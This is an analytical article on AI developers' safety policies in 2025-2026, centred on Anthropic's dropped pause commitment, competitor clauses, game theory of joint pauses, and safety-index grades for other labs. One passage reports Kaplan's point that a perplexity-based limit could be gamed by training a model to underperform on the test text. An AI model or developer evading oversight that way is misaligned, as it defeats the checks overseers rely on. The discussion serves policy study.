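| Security against hackers working for powerful states | Required at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| A documented case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could do a junior researcher's job | A recommendation for the industry, at a higher threshold |
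| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from a lower level |
| Careful rivals | No provision | Anthropic matches them |
| Regular reports | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Future goals | Few details | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding |
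| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of the Risk Report itself in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. It will wait for a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Separately, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more than the rival paid, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

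Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals are careful or far behind. The promises it withdrew were about more powerful models, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

In the Risk Reports, unlike in system cards, Anthropic has to judge the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The public can therefore learn from a report that Anthropic considers a model dangerous and is releasing it anyway, whereas under the old policy the public was supposed to learn of the danger from a pause.

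In the most likely case, where several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, version 3.0 would allow a release that the old policy would have stopped. Anthropic therefore abandoned its pause commitment, though it also added useful practices.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments don't cover. This clarifies that the company is free to pause but doesn't require it to. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers, which is a real gain in independence. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive the complete Risk Reports, but since July only some employees, at least 200, are guaranteed to see them unredacted. This weakens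 oversight, because staff who can compare the full report with the public one are among the few people who could notice that Anthropic had cut too much.

### Anthropic's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. His essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), is more candid than the company's announcement, although he is defending his own work and, as one commenter pointed out, stands to gain from Anthropic's success. Together, the essay and the announcement give four main reasons for the change.

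The first reason is that Anthropic's tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic already had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold when it was unsure, and it did so in May 2025. The uncertainty does more to weaken the hope that a pause would alarm the world. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks that a company pausing alone during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

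Anthropic also blames the political climate, writing that Washington has come to favour competitiveness and growth and that discussion of safety has yet to make much progress there. That was a fair description of federal politics in February 2026, although California, New York and the European Union had all passed AI laws. Karnofsky himself says that the lack of regulation was not new and did not prompt the change. Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

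The third reason is that no company can build the required safeguards alone. The announcement quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a strong argument against promising that level of security, but a weaker one against promising the level below, which Anthropic also turned into a recommendation for the industry. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

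But the pause commitment was meant for exactly this situation, since Anthropic would not have needed to promise a pause if it could always finish its safeguards in time. Karnofsky's argument shows that keeping the promise would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Whether it would also have been pointless depends on what rivals would have done, and he is confident that some of them would have treated a pause as an opportunity. An Anthropic executive made the same point to *TIME*, saying it made no sense to promise alone while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

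The fourth reason, which Karnofsky explains in most detail, is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, which would greatly harm the company and bring little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

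This is probably the best of the four arguments, partly because it is embarrassing for a company to admit. It applies to any rule under which a company decides for itself whether it must stop. But Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure on its staff by keeping the pause and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. That would have meant giving up much more control than the new policy does.

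### Did the promise achieve anything?

Anthropic never paused under the policy, but the policy still changed the company's behavior. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on biological weapons without something like the policy. The filters that provide this resistance require work from many departments with different priorities, and they annoy customers when they block harmless questions. A public goal gave the people responsible for safety grounds to insist on the filters anyway.

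Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak target was. Security against state hackers seemed so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope they would not need to meet the standard soon. Anthropic wrote the Frontier Safety Roadmap with this in mind. If the company misses a goal, the penalty is embarrassment, which Karnofsky admits is weaker than having to stop training.

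By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how long to keep users' data. This is only mild evidence that the roadmap works, because launching a project is much easier than completing one. A company that writes its own goals can choose some it expects to meet, so its record on the harder ones will be better evidence of whether the risk of embarrassment is enough to make it follow through.

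### Trust and the excuse for rivals

Many critics agreed that Anthropic should change the policy but thought it had broken a promise by doing so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change openly and well before the promise would have applied. But he thinks people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made future cooperation harder, both among companies and with governments.

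The dispute is about how firm the promise was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Those conversations were private, but a similar exchange took place in public. When someone complained in an online discussion that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the change, he said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and that Anthropic could always move them.

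Hubinger's distinction is accurate, but it would have been more useful in 2023 to people deciding whether to trust Anthropic or work there. Some advocates had presented a pause as a real possibility. For example, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* said that policies like Anthropic's increased the chance of a pause if safeguards weren't ready, but could not replace regulation. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and Habryka confirms that Karnofsky had been consistent about this. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

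Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. If a company can break a promise without consequences whenever it has a good reason, outsiders can learn from the promise only that the company will do what seems best to it at the time, which they could have assumed anyway.

Williams and Freund of GovAI viewed the change negatively at first, then more positively. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a worrying report will not alarm people as a pause would have. They also think the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or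 a board vote before it releases a very capable model. These are good suggestions, because Anthropic could keep both promises whatever its rivals did.

### What rivals had already written

Critics also worried that Anthropic had given other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. Three of its largest rivals needed such an excuse less because they already took competitors into account in their frameworks.

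OpenAI added its clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but the minimum level of OpenAI's safeguards still depends on its least careful serious competitor.

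Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In its February 2025 framework, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless everyone used them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later in version 3.0. Meta needed no separate clause, because its "uniquely enable" test already compared its models with those of its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic had specifically ruled out measuring danger this way.

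A company with a competitor clause can promise more than it otherwise would, since it won't have to hold back while competitors go ahead. But outsiders can't tell in advance whether it will keep the promise. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, though it usually knows little about them.

### A game for two companies

Anthropic's policy calls the underlying difficulty a "collective action problem", in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A small example shows when this happens. Two equally matched companies each decide whether to pause while they build better safeguards. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B.

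| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking won't help, because each company would want to break an agreement to pause even if certain the other would keep it.

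Now suppose both companies recognise that the danger is shared. The one that races ahead alone may cause a disaster that ruins it too, so continuing alone is worth only 2.5. If B pauses, A now prefers to pause as well, since a joint pause is worth 3. A joint pause has become stable, because neither company gains by leaving it. But it is also stable for both to continue, since a company that pauses alone still gets nothing. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

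Pausing is better for A only if A thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to pause too. If *p* is the probability A gives to B pausing, then pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average and continuing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. If pausing alone were worth 1 to A instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 67 per cent.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses AI safety in these terms. It argues that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more from cooperating together, lose less when others let them down, gain less from exploiting others' caution, and fare worse when nobody cooperates. Lowering the value of continuing alone from 4 to 2.5 reduces the gain from exploiting others' caution. Outside checks on whether a company has paused would raise trust.

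A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. If company A had five rivals that made independent decisions, and its own pause would be worthwhile only if they all paused too, A would need to be about 96 per cent sure that each would pause to be 80 per cent sure that all five would. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has this weakness, because it applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model is careful.

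A company can still persuade a rival to pause by credibly promising to match the rival's decision. Even in the original prisoner's dilemma, if B is certain that A will copy its decision, B pauses, because it gets 3 points if both pause and 2 if both continue. But B must trust A to keep its promise once B has paused, when A could gain an extra point by continuing. Anthropic now depends on promises of this kind, which are harder to believe from a company that recently withdrew a more general one.

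Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits the real situation. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. If such a company also saw little danger, it might value a joint pause at only 1, less than the 2 it gets when everyone continues. It would then refuse to join even if it were sure the others would pause, and only a government could make it stop. Karnofsky's account of the problem therefore differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, although he led the policy's rewrite. Inspections and shared data would help companies that want to pause but don't trust each other, but they wouldn't get an unwilling company to pause.

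### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for a public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, one of the points at which its old promise would have mattered. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

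Version 3.4 of the policy defines two ways to reach that threshold. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, with automated research as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one means 81-fold growth. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough to achieve this.

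Anthropic's statement about its rate of progress points to the second route. In the summer, its models still had some way to go on the first route. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent on the company's test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, up from 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

Five days before the filing, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. This suggests that the acceleration Anthropic said it expected had already begun. Anthropic and METR could both be right, because the threshold concerns AI abilities as a whole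 and METR measured only well-specified tasks. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That worry is legitimate, but a company would also give this reason if the evidence were embarrassing. METR at least saw the material. It had also seen unpublished evidence for the February report, including an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

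Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold required Anthropic to carry out the relevant parts of its roadmap, but not to pause. Those parts include ambitious security research, central records of all its important development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than its public bug bounty. The next Risk Report to cover such a model must also go to outside reviewers if the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion, so this could become the strongest outside check Anthropic has accepted.

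The threshold also triggers Anthropic's promises about competitors, but these promises probably won't delay anything. OpenAI and Google were releasing models of similar strength that autumn, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach the threshold. It would be equally hard to show that every competitor had contained the risk of catastrophe.

Under the previous policy, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between pausing and invoking the competitor clause after making the same announcement. The old threshold for dramatic acceleration likewise covered both progress that Anthropic projected and progress it had observed, and according to Karnofsky, crossing it would have required a pause or a slowdown. In February, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, Anthropic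 announced that it had crossed the one for dramatic acceleration.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that companies are more honest about thresholds when honesty doesn't force them to stop, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing. It also supports critics who said that Anthropic would withdraw the promise before it required any sacrifice. The incentive may even have reversed, because a company about to sell shares has some reason to tell investors that AI is speeding up its research. An announcement that would once have required it to stop work may now help it raise money.

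OpenAI paused briefly twice in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and during its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, without a promise like the one Anthropic withdrew. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Interruptions of a few weeks don't refute him, since he was thinking of pauses that might last years, but they do show that a company can stop briefly when the danger is specific and it knows what to fix.

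### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it in steps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

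Anthropic's main objection to its own promise was that it would have to wait alone. No company would have to do so if every leading company accepted the same limit, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, and companies already track similar measures during training.

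Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, can make it far better at programming without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more of that training. Kaplan also thought the measure too easy to game, since a company could, for instance, train its model to predict the test text badly in order to seem below the limit.

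These objections are serious because a joint pause requires assurance that companies are really holding to the limit, and they could appear to respect this one while their models kept improving. A better measure would probably combine several tests and let outsiders run them, but it would be harder to agree on. Neither company has promised to stop at any particular level, and the proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether safeguards were adequate. Kaplan did publish Anthropic's perplexity figures with his reply, which gave its rivals one measurement to compare with their own.

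## Why companies in the same market differ: xAI, Meta, Mistral and others

Anthropic blamed competition for much of its change of course, but companies facing the same competitors treat safety very differently. By summer 2026, Meta had expanded its safety framework, xAI had lost the co-founder who led its safety work, and Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul two years earlier.

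### Nine companies graded

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of these companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

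| Company | Overall | Score | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D− | D | F |
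| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | F | F |

Existential safety covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and nobody scored above D+ for it.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves were smaller than they sound, because Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all received a D in December 2025. The overall score is the average of the six areas, so gaining one full letter in one area adds about 0.17, enough to have lifted xAI to a D−. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to be explained by a one-letter difference in one area.

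xAI actually did better than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment and safety frameworks. It ranks below them mainly because it got an F for current harms, where they each got a C−. The institute had just added two indicators to that area, one of them on serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children. Part of xAI's fall therefore reflects harm to the public and a change in the scoring, and doesn't show that its testing got worse.

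Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. This probably makes the grades harsher, especially for companies whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. But it doesn't explain Meta's rise well, since Meta has lobbied against several AI safety laws.

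Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. It argued that customers who download a model's weights can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the model for themselves. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training. But a company that publishes weights can still write a safety framework, and it can test a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

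### xAI

xAI's first framework, a draft from February 2025, exempted everything the company was already building. xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development" and planned to update it within three months. The Midas Project noticed when the deadline of 10 May passed without an update, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July the company released Grok 4, still without a final framework and, for several weeks, without a model card.

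xAI published its final framework, which covered malicious use and loss of control, on 20 August 2025, more than three months late. In November it published a model card for Grok 4.1 that gave scores on biology, chemistry and hacking tests but did not assign the model to a risk tier. On 31 December, the day before California's law took effect, xAI issued a renamed version of the framework. It published another version, which used terms from the EU's code, on 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU could start fining companies (xAI, 2026).

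xAI kept producing safety documents, usually when a summit or a law called for one, but it lost people who might have put them into practice. Devin Kim, an engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. He sued in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. By then six of the twelve founders had gone, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

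Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different account, which The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

These accounts call for some caution, because Kim wants something from the company and the former employees are anonymous. "Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI ran and published some tests. But the accounts fit what outsiders could see. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and xAI skipped the institute's survey for the first time. xAI's framework is most likely a case of symbolic adoption, although nobody outside the company has seen how it decides on a release.

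### Meta

Meta used to be the large American developer most openly sceptical of catastrophic risk. Its head of global affairs compared discussion of it to a "moral panic". In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see, though he took biological weapons more seriously.

In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang. Before joining, Wang had co-written a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligence to engineer biological weapons. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of such warnings, left that November. Meta then published a fuller framework and a long safety report on its model Muse Spark.

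According to the report on Muse Spark, the model without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower", the level at which its framework allows a release. Outsiders can't tell from the report alone how well the safeguards work, but they can see that the framework required them.

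Meta still has large gaps in its safety practices. It promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, but had not done so by June. Reviewers complained that the board has no power over releases and that Meta enforces an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. Meta has also weakened an earlier commitment to pause, as have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

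California's law may have caused some of Meta's improvement, but xAI had to obey the same law and was trying to catch up with the same leading companies. xAI also revised its framework, yet it received a D− for risk assessment, while Meta received a D+. The law may explain why both companies published documents, but Meta's new leadership is a more plausible reason for the difference between those documents.

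These grades are already somewhat out of date. By late July, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

### Mistral

Mistral is the only company in the index whose conduct closely matches its words, and both are dismissive of extreme risks. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about such risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies obtain rules to lock out smaller ones. He has also said there is little scientific evidence for claims such as that language models can help people make biological weapons. The index records no dangerous-capability evaluations for Mistral Large 3, the model it assessed, and no commitment by Mistral to tell governments about serious incidents.

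Mensch had not softened his position by September 2026, when he told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

A week later Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It described the model as the best open one for important business uses, including cybersecurity. *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 29 October that the weights had been published on schedule. Mistral had set the date before the preview could reveal any problems, at a time when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all restricting the cyber abilities of their strongest models. The release wasn't necessarily reckless, because Mistral's model was probably weaker than theirs.

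### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

Chinese developers do less voluntarily partly because their government requires more. Before launching a public AI service, a company must file its algorithms with regulators and pass a security assessment. It must also report unlawful content to the authorities and label AI-made content, a step that American companies promised the White House they would take voluntarily. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover.

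These rules mostly concern content, though. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses help with weapons or loss of control. A draft Shanghai standard lists biological weapons and self-replication as potential dangers, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. Chinese companies often prepare for a draft before it becomes law, so a final standard could change their conduct quickly. For now, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no published safety framework, and only Z.ai had promised one, in Seoul.

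Chinese law can't explain why Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek differ, because it applies to all three. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and reviewers gave Alibaba credit for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey or make a similar disclosure. But the institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so its silence is weak evidence of what its managers believe.

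Cumming (2025) notes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until people can control it and the public supports it. No other company leader in the index signed. Yet Z.ai released its flagship model, GLM-5, with no published tests of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

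### Threat or opportunity

These differences may come partly from how managers categorize issues. In *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987), Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued that managers sort a new issue into a familiar category, usually "threat" or "opportunity", and that the label then affects what they do. Managers see an opportunity if they expect to gain and feel in control, and a threat if they expect to lose and feel they have little control. After choosing a label, they notice facts that fit it and tend to fill gaps with what they expect to find. Dutton and Jackson proposed this as a theory and did not test it.

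*Characteristics of Innovation and Innovation Adoption in Public Organizations* (2009), by Fariborz Damanpour and Marguerite Schneider, tested whether managers' attitudes matter. Across 25 innovations in 725 American local governments, adoption depended on the managers as well as on the innovation, and governments whose managers favoured innovation adopted more. This supports the general idea, but local governments don't face the pressure from faster rivals that AI companies do. Favouring innovation is also different from worrying about disasters, so an AI executive who loves innovation might be keener to launch a model than to test it.

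Anthropic and Z.ai have both used CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real software, but for different purposes. Anthropic included it in its assessment of the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7, while Z.ai published GLM-5's score, 43.2 per cent, as a measure of how good the model was. Z.ai had already paid to run the test, so the cost of testing can't be the reason it didn't address risk.

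Executives' statements about AI's dangers only roughly predict their companies' conduct. Leaders of the four top-ranked companies have all taken catastrophic risk seriously in public, and Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses it, ranked last. This comparison is partly circular because one of the 37 indicators is how leaders talk about extreme risks. But the risk assessment grades, which exclude that indicator, show the same pattern.

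Musk is the main exception. Few executives have called AI a threat for longer. He described it as humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, supported California's stricter bill a decade later, and told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all".

The contradiction is smaller if we separate a manager's view of AI from his view of a particular safeguard. According to the former employee, Musk saw restrictions on Grok as censorship. Someone can fear a future superintelligence and still resent a filter on today's chatbot, and his attitude to the filter decides whether engineers get to build it. Mensch doubts the danger, and he also regards safety rules as a weapon that larger rivals use against him.

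Leaders within the same company can also emphasize different risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Paris summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google DeepMind has a detailed framework and tests regularly, while industry groups that include Google have opposed state safety laws. This may be because each man's view prevails in the decisions he controls.

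Sam Altman's record fits the theory less well. His public warnings have become milder since 2023, and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Over roughly the same period, OpenAI built what reviewers consider the broadest set of risk tests in the industry. Its staff, its earlier promises and the growing power of its models probably influenced that testing more than Altman's views did.

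### What experts wanted in 2023

Agreement among experts doesn't predict conduct very well either. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied came from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that, on average, they agreed with all 50 practices in the survey. Agreement reached 98 per cent for five of them: risk assessment before release, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party model audits, restrictions on use, and red-teaming.

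Three years later, the Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it assessed ran capability tests, but said that almost none obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Both practices had the same near-unanimous support, but far more companies adopted capability tests, probably because an audit takes some control away from the company.

The survey was not a forecast, and its sample made high agreement likely. The researchers chose people who worked on the subject, and those who thought the exercise misguided had little reason to reply. Respondents also spoke for themselves, not their employers, and many would have had no say over a launch date. Mistral was just starting up, and Musk did not announce xAI until that July, so the survey provides little evidence of the views of the people who went on to run them.

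### Other explanations

Company size only partly explains these differences. Alibaba scored much lower than Anthropic despite being far larger. Mistral's modest budget may well limit its ability to test for biological risks, but a safety framework costs little to write, and Magic, a small start-up, published one in 2024.

Customer type doesn't explain the ranking either, since Mistral and Anthropic both sell mainly to businesses but finished at opposite ends of it. Business customers might still influence safety by asking for different things. Mistral advertises "sovereign AI", meaning that customers can run and modify the model themselves. A buyer who wants independence from American suppliers may not ask whether the model was tested for its ability to help build weapons.

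Staff pressure fits the ranking better. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the superintelligence statement, and nobody from Meta, xAI or Mistral did. But fifteen is a small number, and a company's safety practices may attract concerned staff rather than result from their pressure, since people who worry about safety prefer to work with others who do. Employees also have little influence over a leader who is happy to see them go, as Musk seems to have been with some of xAI's founders.

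Founder control can move a company toward or away from voluntary safety practices. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Musk dominates xAI, and the two companies moved in opposite directions. A powerful founder can quickly adopt or drop a practice, so safety at such a company depends heavily on one person's opinion and whom he hires.

The strongest alternative explanations to managers' beliefs are whether a company publishes its model weights and whether it trails the leaders. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all publish weights for important models, and all are behind the leading American companies. A company in that position has the most to lose from a delay, and it can argue that its model adds little danger because stronger ones already exist. That argument would be more convincing if the lag were long. A follower eight months behind will reach each dangerous level of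 ability eight months after the leader, and it may then give the weights to everyone.

Nine companies are too few to separate these causes, particularly when publishing weights, trailing the leaders and being Chinese so often go together. Changes within one company are more informative. Meta's safety work improved after its reorganisation, although its founder, most of its business and many of its customers stayed the same. This is decent evidence that managers affect safety practices, though not necessarily through their beliefs, because Wang may have brought better staff or a bigger budget as well as a different opinion.

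### Convenient beliefs

Executives' stated beliefs may also be excuses for what they already wanted to do. Mensch sells open models, and his business would suffer if governments decided that open models were dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 per cent, and his product seems more impressive if it is powerful enough to be frightening. Mensch accuses large companies of exaggerating the danger for commercial reasons, but both he and Amodei could sincerely hold views that also help their businesses.

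A statement is stronger evidence of conviction when the speaker loses something by making it. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had also said he would support a pause. All of them made their support conditional on other companies and countries stopping too, and none offered to go first, so they give up almost nothing unless the others agree. Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models without restrictions is better evidence, because the company lost the contract.

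It also helps to check whether a leader held an opinion before it suited his business. Mensch was playing down extreme risks in 2024, but he was already selling open models by then, so the dates don't settle whether he believes what he said. Wang gave his warning before he joined Meta. Musk's came nine years before he founded xAI, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing for Grok. If he meant it, his fear of AI did not lead him to build a serious safety team.

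## The 2026 White House accord on audits and controls

On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, whose companies treat safety very differently, signed a short document at the White House. In it, six companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and critics had worried that rivals would loosen their promises too.

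The accord doesn't reverse that retreat. The companies promised to let others check their work, but they could do everything in the accord and still release every model on schedule, whereas a pause commitment can stop a release. The promise still matters because most developers had avoided truly independent audits until then.

### Proposals for testing, then the break-ins

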